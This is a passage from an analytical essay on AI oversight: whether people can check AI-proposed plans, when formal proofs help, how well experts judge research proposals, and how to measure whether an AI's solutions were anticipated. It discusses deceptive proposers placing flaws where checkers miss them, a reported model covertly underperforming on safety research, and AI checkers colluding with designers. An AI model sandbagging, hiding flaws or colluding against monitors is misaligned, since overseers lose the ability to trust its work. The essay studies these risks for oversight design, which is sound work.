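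## What people can recognise as a solution once they see it

An overseer may not need to have thought of an AI's plan, or to understand all of it, if they can tell a good plan from a bad one when they see it. How often they can tell depends on whether they see the plan alone, the plan with an explanation, or the plan's results.

### Plan, explanation and results

A chemist who sees only the molecular structure of a proposed drug may have no idea what it does. An explanation would name the process in the body that the drug is supposed to affect, and give the evidence from cells and animals. The results are what happens to patients who take it. R, the chance that the assessor correctly judges that a solution works, normally rises as the assessor sees first the structure, then the explanation, then the results.

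Results are the most reliable guide to whether a plan is a solution because they do not depend on anybody's theory being right, but somebody has to act on the plan to get them. People can try a plan and reverse it if it goes wrong, provided that it can be undone. If the harm would be irreversible, they have to judge the plan beforehand, either by itself or with its explanation, because the results would come too late to prevent the harm.

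In item 3 of his list, in the edition that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems whose failures they survive. But they can't learn from the worst mistakes of a system powerful enough to kill everyone. He thinks practically all of the danger comes from having to get things right on the first critical try.

A small trial helps because it gives some results early. But the claim that the full plan will go the same way is still part of the explanation, which may be wrong. Some plans also lose their chance of success once anyone tries them. Yudkowsky points out that nobody would get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice.

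The results of a plan can also come too late to prevent harm, even when the plan looks easy to stop. Companies sold thalidomide from 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. A patient could tell within a day that it eased her nausea, but the birth defects it caused appeared months later, and doctors took years to connect them with the drug. By the time companies began to withdraw it in 1961, it had harmed thousands of children.

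### Doing the task and doing no other harm

Those patients were right that the drug worked. Judging that a plan does its task is different from judging that it causes no other harm, and R covers only the first judgement.

Recognising that a plan is safe is usually much harder than recognising that it achieves the task. The reviewer knows what outcome the task requires, so they know where to look. A harm could turn up anywhere, and the reviewer will mostly look in the places they have thought of. Suppose a reviewer always detects a harm if they test for it, but has only a 70 percent chance of thinking of the harm that a particular plan would do. They will then approve that plan 30 percent of the time. So recognising a plan as safe still depends on foresight, though the reviewer has to foresee the harm rather than the plan.

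They can sometimes avoid this by ruling out a whole class of harms at once, for example by running a program on a computer with no network connection. But this doesn't work for a plan to change the world, because the plan has to have effects outside the computer.

Yudkowsky makes this point about AI in general in item 29. An AGI's outputs take effect in the real world, which he calls "a huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain", and he concludes that people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether it will do good or harm. It is hard to deny that people do not fully know the world, but engineers can usually tell from drawings whether a bridge will be sound, because new bridges resemble old ones and past failures have taught engineers what to look for. Item 29 is therefore strongest for plans unlike anything people have tried, such as a pivotal act.

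Item 30 is about whether people could understand *all* the effects of an AI's actions beforehand. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a bridge either, such as which couples will meet because of it. An overseer only needs to rule out the terrible effects, which is easier but may still be too hard when the plan is unfamiliar.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky's list in 2022. Christiano called the claim that humans could not check an AI's contributions, for example to alignment research, probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking is much easier than finding in virtually every field. Asked for examples, he gave these:

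- It is easier to recognise a good paper in computer science than to write one. In theory, even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea. In machine learning, the reader may need more data than the paper contains, such as an independent replication.
- It is easier to check software than to write it, if the checker can run it, get clear explanations and have the author write good tests.
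- It is easier to see that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena than to invent quantum mechanics.
- It is easier to tell that someone has built a good GPU than to build one, at least if the checker can run experiments on it.

He thought the same was true of philosophy, forecasting and ideas about alignment, but acknowledged that the evidence there is less objective.

In most of these examples, people judge a solution by its results. They run the GPU or the software, repeat the experiment, or compare the theory with phenomena they have already observed. Christiano was less sure about judging a GPU from its design and manufacturing process, where he had less firsthand experience. His examples are therefore good evidence about plans that people can safely try. For plans they cannot safely try, the relevant examples are theoretical papers and ideas about alignment, and only the papers have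 an accepted way to settle disagreements.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks Christiano is wrong even about ordinary products. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, carpet, refrigerator or sink, he would usually find a fault he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such faults, companies have little reason to fix them.

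One of his examples, which he and Christiano have debated, is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the house through the hose, and warm outside air leaks in to replace it. Someone standing in front of it feels cold air and concludes that it works well. Even with the machine running in front of them, they would have to know to measure the temperature in the other rooms to notice the problem.

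Wentworth expects the same when people delegate alignment work to AI. People do not fully know what they want or what to pay attention to, so the work will have faults they never think to look for. He gives Christiano's view almost no chance of being basically right, though he still thinks people might succeed in handing most alignment work to AI.

One reader replied that a product can be worth buying even if a huge research effort would improve it, and that closer looks at popular products had mostly revealed clever features rather than hidden faults. Another replied that a good code reviewer sends back anything they cannot follow, so bad code gets through only when the reviewer wrongly feels sure about it, which this reader thought was rare.

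This second reply matters for safety because an overseer who cannot judge every plan correctly can still reject the ones they are unsure about. They will then approve a bad plan only if they are wrongly confident in it. But they will also reject good plans they cannot follow. If transformative tasks need such plans, a strict overseer ends up with the safe-but-useless system of Yudkowsky's item 5.

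Several people on both sides brought up P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as filling in a very large sudoku grid. The question is whether a computer can also solve all of these problems quickly, and most researchers believe it can't. If they are right, checking a solution is easier than finding one for some problems in NP.

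A commenter on Wentworth's essay replied that most real problems are not in NP. For example, someone shopping for a refrigerator cannot write down a test for whether a given model is the best one for their long-term values. If an AI gave them a proof that it was, they could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Another reader objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a computational problem, so asking whether it is in NP makes no sense. That seems correct, and it clarifies the original complaint, which is that the buyer cannot begin checking because they cannot state what to check.

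The same comment describes a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails at launch, the worker who built one connector cannot tell whether the connector was to blame. Finding out would be a large and expensive project. In that case, the assessor cannot tell even from the results whether a given piece of work was good.

Christiano and Wentworth are partly answering different questions, because checking a plan can be far easier than finding it and still not be easy enough. If people would need a thousand years to find a plan and one percent of that time to check it, checking would take ten years. More time may not help if they do not know which questions to ask.

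### Mistakes, and proposers who want to mislead

People can accept a flawed solution even in mathematics, where checking should be easiest because the whole argument is on the page. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap.

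Kempe showed that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, coloured the rest with four colours, and put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed he could make both. Heawood found a map on which each swap works by itself but making both gives two adjoining regions the same colour. A computer-assisted proof showed in 1976 that four colours are enough for every map, but what remained of Kempe's argument proves only that five are enough.

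Kempe was not trying to fool anyone, but a dishonest proposer can choose where to put the flaw. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad plan in 100. An honest proposer's mistake then has a one percent chance of getting through. But a dishonest proposer who can predict the checker's verdicts and considers 1,000 bad plans will find about ten that would pass, and needs only one. An error rate measured on honest work is therefore weak evidence of how the checker would do against an opponent. For the same reason, an experienced auditor can pass the accounts of a fraudulent company.

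In item 31, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, so they cannot rely on its behaviour to learn anything it wants to hide, including how capable it is. In item 30, he says that people could not guarantee that a plan was safe even if it came from a human who was only as smart as they are and was trying to fool them.

Christiano answered a similar objection with the example of computer hardware. People who try their hardest to make hardware that others will *think* is useful typically end up making useful hardware. Someone could try to make hardware that only looks useful, but he thought this would be much harder, and that recognising an argument exposing the fake would be easier than producing the fake. This is plausible when the question is whether the hardware works, because buyers test that. But those tests wouldn't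 reveal a hidden function that lets the maker switch the chips off, because the chips would perform just as well with it.

An AI could mislead people without proposing anything harmful, by holding back good ideas. People would have trouble telling whether it was withholding these ideas or was unable to produce them, and someone who checks only the proposals they receive will not notice that better ones are missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that one of OpenAI's models did worse on safety research without disclosing it. He considers this alarming even if that model is not directly dangerous, because a misaligned AI that sabotaged safety research could help make its successors misaligned too.

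### Proofs that people did not foresee but can check

The clearest recent examples of unforeseen but checkable work are the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and many rules, where each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the rules from there. According to the conjecture, it is at least as hard as every problem in NP to tell puzzles in which some solution obeys almost all of the rules from puzzles in which no solution obeys more than a tiny fraction. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers is just as hard.

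OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026, and Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward one for many years, read the paper that night. Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a solution, so that a few random spot checks reveal whether it is written correctly. Specialists already had the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz wrote that this was neither and called it "alien craziness". She still thought there might be another proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural.

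Her remarks nearly list what one expert would have tried, and the code that worked is not among them. The proof was less surprising when described in more general terms. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had spent the months before on a weaker relative of the conjecture, about "4-to-1" games. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they too used a new code. They posted their 95 pages on September 14, three days after Minzer first heard that OpenAI might have a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls their work a milestone in its own right. If someone had asked Minzer's team that summer how to prove the full conjecture, they might well have suggested using a new code, but not the specific one that worked.

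Moshkovitz thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost no human yet understood any of the hundreds of proofs OpenAI had released, but he was fairly sure that this one was correct because it came with a formal version in Lean.

Lean breaks a proof into very small steps. A short program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from something already proved. The kernel does not use the author's explanation, so a persuasive one makes no difference. Kempe would have had to supply the missing step about the two swaps, and Lean would have rejected any attempt. An author who wants to mislead also gains nothing by searching through a thousand bad proofs, unless the kernel has a bug.

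Checking a proof in this way is also harmless. People have to risk a drug's effects to be sure that it works, but they can be as sure of a formal proof by running the checker before anyone relies on the theorem. The result of the check also doesn't depend on who thought of the method. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using, which OpenAI denied. As Scientific American reported, the certification in Lean all but guaranteed that the proof was correct, whoever was right about its origin.

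Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that it means what the theorem is supposed to mean. A careless author could accidentally prove a claim about "every even prime number greater than two", which would be true whatever it said, because there are no such numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a library of formal proofs, as saying that human experts have to read the part of the code that states the theorem. Some of OpenAI's formal versions appeared to him to prove only parts of the papers' statements, or weaker versions of them.

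Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. According to Aaronson, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November is millions of lines long, but stating the hypothesis takes only a few lines, plus the definitions it uses. If people can check the statement and those definitions, they can trust the proof without understanding it.

Results without a formal version are much harder for readers to check. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and about 42 percent had a formal version three days later. By then the company had withdrawn three because of a misplaced minus sign. OpenAI itself warned that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a specific error in several papers in his field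 because they were too vague to count as verifiable proofs. By the code reviewer's rule he should reject them, even though some may be right.

### Why most practical plans have no proof checker

To check a practical plan in the same way, people would need an exact statement of what they want, including every harm they want to avoid, and a set of true axioms about the world. The refrigerator buyer has no such statement. The axioms are less of a problem in software, but even there, according to the comment on the refrigerator, writing a formal specification of what a contractor's code should do can take as much work as writing the code. For anything physical, a proof applies only to a model. An engineer can prove that the bridge in the drawings will stand, but not that the supplier delivered the steel they specify.

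A proof can also meet its specification and still be dangerous to use. If an AI found a fast way to factor large numbers, Lean could confirm that the method works, but not that publishing it is wise. Anybody who had the method could read messages encrypted with RSA.

Some research tasks have a partial equivalent, a score that anyone can measure. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls these "number-go-up tasks" and suggests that people can delegate them even to AI systems they do not trust. One example is making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Anthropic used this approach when it had Claude search for ways to fix specific faults in other models. Each proposed fix took about half an hour of training, and a benchmark measured whether it worked. The company cites Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where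 flawed human judgement would let their errors pass.

But a score has the same weakness as a formal statement. The racing boat earned its points, but they didn't measure how well it raced. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to express as a score. Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models matters most for a system nobody can safely test, and frmsaul acknowledges that this is one of the hard questions to score.

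### Judging research proposals

When no score or proof is available, people have to rely on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well judgement works for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and the study recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

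Before the discussions, pairs of researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After the discussions, when researchers were strongly confident in their revised judgements, researchers from the other discussion agreed with them 68 percent of the time. The final test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher also scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The team estimates that other experts agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

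The 77 percent agreement is only an estimate because different people often scored the two proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both. The test also leaves out every pair on which the first researcher was unsure or saw little difference, so the 77 percent describes the easier cases.

Agreement is not the same as being right, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. But we can estimate what the numbers would mean if every pair had a right answer. If two researchers each find it with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

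a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53 percent then means each of them is right about 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 77 percent means each is right about 87 percent of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, as people with similar training often do, their true accuracy is lower than these figures.

The team also used recordings of the discussions to classify the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text and unclear standards accounted for another 11 percent. A better explanation could settle most of these disagreements. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which often only results could settle. In 21 percent, they weighed qualities like importance and novelty differently,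 so they might still have disagreed after seeing the results. The remaining disagreements had other causes.

A good explanation can also make a weak proposal look better than it is. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI proposals closest to the human work on presentation and furthest behind it on likelihood of success, so they evidently weren't judging by polish alone. But a hurried reviewer who treats clear writing as a sign of careful thought would judge AI proposals less accurately than human ones.

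Judgement improves a great deal when results are available. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test in which an AI designs experiments on a research problem, sees the results and decides what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time. Predicting which proposals experts will prefer is a different skill, so scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI can be good at research when it can see what its experiments do, yet poor at predicting experts' preferences. Overseers who have to approve an irreversible plan must also judge it before they can see its results.

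### What AI help with checking adds and assumes

AI systems can already help people check work they could not check alone. When Moshkovitz wanted to know what the new code's noise test was for, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. An AI can also read millions of lines without tiring and look for flaws that a person would not think of. This partly answers Wentworth, since a helper can suggest which questions to ask. Christiano's remark about fake hardware suggests that people would only need to recognise that the helper had found a flaw, not find it themselves.

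This assumes the helper is good at the kind of judgement required. In *TASTE*, reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs this affected. People can correct for faults like these once they know about them.

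Some studies report much better agreement. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of human reviewers on 34 of 39 pairs of proposals, or 87 percent. But those 39 were selected from 60 pairs because the reviewers had a clear majority on them, and all 60 had been chosen because the AI gave the same verdict whichever proposal came first. Agreement among the reviewers was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 87 percent therefore mostly reflects how well the AI does on cases people find clear.

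Using several AI systems as checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. All three will miss it less than one percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they have the same blind spot. In the second case, their agreement will make people more confident than they should be. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) gives some reason for concern. In a study of astronomy questions, two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was three times as high as that between the two human raters. Each model agreed with the expert about as well as another person did, but the second model added less than an independent opinion would have.

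People also have to trust that the helper is trying to help. In item 35, Yudkowsky imagines one AI checking another's designs for tiny machines, when neither wants what people want. The designer could commit to sharing whatever it gains with any checker that approves the design, and a checker able to verify that commitment would have a reason to approve it. He thinks such a deal requires systems well above human level. Below that level, overseers can reduce the risk by mixing plans with known flaws in with the real plans and seeing whether the helper reports the flaws. This works only if the helper cannot tell planted flaws from real ones, and people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already thought of.

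## How to measure whether a solution was anticipated

The simplest test, showing people a solution and asking whether they could have foreseen it, is unreliable because of hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was.

### Why asking afterwards fails

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003) reports three experiments on the bias. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's 1814 war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students received only the account. The others were also told that one of the four outcomes had happened, which for most of them was false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 comparisons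 of this kind, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

In the second experiment, 80 other students read an outcome but had to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

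The third experiment most resembles judging whether an expert would have foreseen an AI's solution. It is sometimes reasonable to raise an estimate of how likely an outcome was after learning that it happened, because the outcome is evidence about the situation. But that does not justify the errors in the last two experiments, where participants had to judge what people would have thought without that evidence.

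Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an archive of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in its main comparisons. The pooled comparisons showed an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The bias may therefore be much weaker in some groups than in others.

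Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found a large gap between foresight and hindsight in the kind of judgement that negligence law requires. They played 76 Stanford students a roughly half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Paying someone to operate the bridge all winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. They told the students that the operator was worth hiring if the chance of such a flood was above 10 percent a year.

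Six of the 25 students (24 percent) who had to decide before any flood chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard almost identical evidence presented as a trial after a flood, and 29 of them (57 percent) found the city liable for not hiring one. The judge also warned 25 of these 51 students about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 14 of the 25 students who heard it found the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that earlier studies had reduced the bias by making people write down reasons for other outcomes. They also accept that a trial may encourage people to assign blame, which could explain part of the gap.

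Both studies asked how likely an event was, rather than whether anyone would have thought of a solution. But someone who has watched the racing boat circle in its lagoon would find it just as hard to list the solutions they would have thought of the day before. A fair test has to use people who have not seen the solution, and the easiest way to be sure of that is to test them before the system runs.

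### Who predicts well

Studies comparing how well different kinds of people predict results can help with choosing an assessor. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), academic experts and non-experts forecast how 15 kinds of payment and encouragement would affect people's effort on a task. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Experts' accuracy did not correlate with their citations, academic rank, field or experience of similar settings. The experts did better than the non-experts overall, but not at ranking the 15 treatments by effect. These results favour a panel over a single famous expert.

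DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied a much larger set of forecasts from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions before their results are known. The set contained 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not help, and more confident forecasts tended to be less accurate. Some people predicted well consistently across studies, so a record of good predictions is a better reason to put someone on a panel than a job title or a confident manner.

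Experts can also misjudge what AI will do in their own field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked three groups to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. About 5 percent of the novices with AI models completed the three main tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The typical virologist had predicted 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without. The typical superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, had predicted 16 and 8 percent, and biosecurity experts' predictions fell in between. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, as there were only 17 virologists and 30 people in each of the other groups. Still, a developer who consulted only these virologists would have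 expected far more novices to succeed than did.

Pooling experts' predictions does not always make them accurate. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave specialists in language processing 45 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in published tests. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right on 22 of the 45, no better than guessing. A language model trained on the results of earlier research got 29 right. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raised the human score to 27, but the researchers identified those specialists from their answers to the same questions, which nobody can do in advance. The benchmark that Sherburn describes has a similar problem, since its human standard is the best of at least two expert attempts at each task. This standard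 is hard for a model to beat, but it overstates what a developer can expect from one expert hired beforehand.

Experts may be better than AI models at knowing which of their predictions to trust. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts and AI models predicted the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20 percent of the time and the models between 14 and 26 percent. Both also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the results they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models' ratings were almost no guide to their accuracy. A human panel should therefore also say where it thinks its list is incomplete.

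Those models are now at least a generation old, and AI is now a serious assessor in its own right. In Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, even GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the results of 70 survey experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on economic trials, using the researchers' published plans. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers.

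Models are less accurate about machine learning itself. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a proposed change would raise or lower a program's score 82 percent of the time. But its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in how much the score changed, and it underestimated the large changes. The study did not test people on the same ideas.

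Researchers studying foresight should therefore include a list written by an AI model, but keep it separate from the lists written by people. They also have to make sure the model has not already seen the answer. Vivalt used only results published after each model's training data ended, switched off web access, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. The models reported remembering no results from the papers in the study, but did recognise some from papers Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public.

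Participants in all of these studies gave a choice, a number or a prediction about a described experiment. To foresee a solution, an assessor must first think of it, and someone good at judging options may be poor at producing them.

### A procedure

The quantity to measure is F, the chance that an assessor would list a solution if asked. The following procedure combines the precautions above.

1. The organisers write down the task, the setting in which the system will run, and the level of description. If they want general methods, they give an example of an entry that is too broad and one that is needlessly exact.
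2. The system's designers, a group of outside experts and an open panel each list possible solutions. All three have the same time, tools and maximum number of entries. Members write their own lists before anyone pools them, so that one person's first idea does not steer the others.
3. The organisers seal the lists. They can leave them with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed the list.
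4. They run the system a fixed number of times, record everything it does, and group the successful runs into distinct solutions.
5. Raters who do not know which group wrote which list decide whether any entry describes each solution.
6. People who have not seen the solutions then judge whether each one works, first by itself, then with an explanation, and finally with its results. They commit to a verdict at each stage. The organisers mix in plans that failed, to catch people who approve everything.

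The designers must not block the solutions on their list between the third step and the fourth. If they did, the system could use only the solutions they had missed, and designers with excellent foresight would appear to have none. A company will want to block dangerous solutions before release, but it should measure foresight on a version without those blocks, in a setting where the solutions can do no harm.

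Asking for a list also changes what the designers expect, so to find out what a company expects in its normal work, the organisers should look at documents it had already written. Since F is a probability, a single list gives only a rough estimate of it. If ten similar panels of experts work separately and seven of them list a solution, F for such a panel is about 0.7.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI agent has to reduce a warehouse's electricity bill. The organisers run it 50 times in a simulation, and it succeeds every time, using 40 different solutions across the runs. The designers had listed 18 of these, the outside experts 30 and the open panel 34.

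The designers therefore failed to anticipate 22 of the 40 solutions, or 55 percent. The experts missed 10, or 25 percent, and the open panel missed six, or 15 percent. Somebody who wants the agent to sound unpredictable can quote 55 percent, and the company's lawyers can quote 15 percent. Both figures are accurate as long as they say whose list they used. We can't tell from these totals how many solutions nobody listed. It could be anywhere from zero to six, because the designers or the experts may have listed some that the open panel missed.

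In the recognition test, a new group of experts sees each of the 40 solutions. Suppose they recognise that 29 work when shown only the solution, and 37 after reading an explanation. They recognise the other three (7.5 percent) only after seeing the simulated bill. They also reject 36 of 40 failed plans, so they are not simply approving everything.

The result also depends on whether the organisers count solutions or runs. Suppose that 35 of the 40 solutions appeared in one run each and the other five in three runs each, for a total of 50 runs. If the designers had listed those five and 13 of the others, their list covered 28 runs. They then failed to anticipate 55 percent of the solutions but only 44 percent of the runs.

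These figures depend on the level of description. One of the solutions that the designers missed was to charge the forklift trucks overnight and feed power from their batteries into the building when electricity was expensive. The designers had listed storing cheap power, but with a large battery in the basement in mind. If the raters compare detailed solutions, the designers missed this one. If they compare general methods, the designers anticipated it. Suppose that the 40 solutions belong to 16 general methods:

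| Group | Detailed solutions missed, out of 40 | General methods missed, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | 22 (55%) | 4 (25%) |
| Outside experts | 10 (25%) | 2 (12.5%) |
| Open panel | 6 (15%) | 1 (about 6%) |

At a still coarser level, everyone expected the agent to use less electricity or cheaper electricity, so the unanticipated share is zero. If a list had to give the exact minute each machine switches on, the share would be close to 100 percent. The recognition figures are the same at every level of detail, because the experts judged the detailed solutions. Sehwag and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real predictions, where accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on free answers, and lowest on exact numbers.

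How specific the list should be depends on what it is for. A safeguard that limits how much power can flow from any battery only needs the list to name the general method, but a safeguard that inspects only the basement battery would miss a solution that uses the forklifts' batteries.

### Vague lists and raters who disagree

A group can get a perfect score by writing vague entries such as "exploits a loophole" or "finds an unusual way to save power". Limiting the number of entries does not prevent this, because one vague entry can match every solution.

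The organisers can detect vague lists by giving the raters some decoys, which are approaches the agent could have tried but did not use to solve the task. The agent's failed attempts are a convenient source. Suppose the experts' list matches 30 of the 40 real solutions and eight of 40 decoys, while another list matches all 40 of each. The second list does not distinguish solutions from decoys. A good list can still match some decoys, because it will include some possibilities that never occur.

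For safety purposes, the organisers could also give each entry to an engineer who has not seen the solutions and ask them to write a check that would detect what the entry describes. If the check misses the solution that the raters matched to the entry, the entry was too vague to help, even if its author had the right idea.

Raters will disagree about some matches however carefully the organisers write the instructions. Suppose two raters agree that the experts listed 27 of the 40 solutions and missed seven, but disagree about the other six. A third rater accepts three of those six, which gives the total of 30. The organisers should also report that the experts missed between 17.5 and 32.5 percent, depending on how the disputed cases are decided.

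These two raters agree on 34 of 40 solutions, or 85 percent, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each had picked 30 solutions at random to call listed, they would still agree 62.5 percent of the time on average. Chance also raises the agreement figure for the specialists in Wen and colleagues' study. On average, each specialist agreed with the majority of five on 75 percent of the pairs, but because each specialist's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would reach 69 percent.

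Matching also leaves many cases undecided. Vivalt's team of models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 economics papers, but could match only 5,307 to a result in the finished papers. Reviewers who could not see the forecasts scored each match from 0 to 100, and the main analysis used the 1,459 questions that remained after further checks. Vivalt acknowledges that this selection could affect the results. In a study of AI solutions, dropping every case that is hard to match would probably remove the strangest solutions, which are the ones it is most important to count.

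### Solutions that have not appeared yet

Fifty runs may not show everything a system can do. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes: how to estimate the probability of things that have not yet turned up in a sample. Their answer, now called the Good–Turing estimate, is

P(the next run shows a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

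where N is the number of runs so far and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

If six of the 16 general methods in the warehouse example appeared in exactly one run each, the chance that the next run shows a new method is about 6/50, or 12 percent. This estimate treats each of the 50 runs in turn as if it had come last. Six of them would then have shown a method that appeared in none of the other 49. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and the real chance could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high.

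The estimate also depends on the level of description. Because 35 of the detailed solutions appeared only once, the chance that the next run produces a new detailed solution is about 35/50, or 70 percent, even though the agent rarely produces a new method.

A new method may still have been anticipated, because it may already be on the designers' list. We can estimate the chance of a new method that isn't on the list by applying the same reasoning to unlisted methods only. Suppose that three of the four methods the designers missed appeared exactly once in 50 runs. The chance that the next run uses a method that is both new and unlisted is then about 3/50, or 6 percent. This estimate works only if the designers sealed their list before the first run. If they added methods as they saw them, they would remove the cases that the estimate counts.

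The estimate gives the total probability of all the methods that have not appeared, but not how many there are or how harmful they are. A dangerous method that the agent uses once in 1,000 runs has about a 95 percent chance of not appearing in 50 runs. If customers then run the agent a million times, it will use that method about 1,000 times. If no method appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the organisers still could not conclude that nothing new would happen.

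The calculation also assumes that the next run takes place under the same conditions as the previous ones. A new model, a longer time limit or an additional tool changes those conditions. If the warehouse agent gains permission to sign contracts, it may find ways to save money that were impossible in all 50 runs, so the 12 percent no longer applies. Similarly, runs in a properly isolated exercise could not have shown how Claude would behave in the hacking tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

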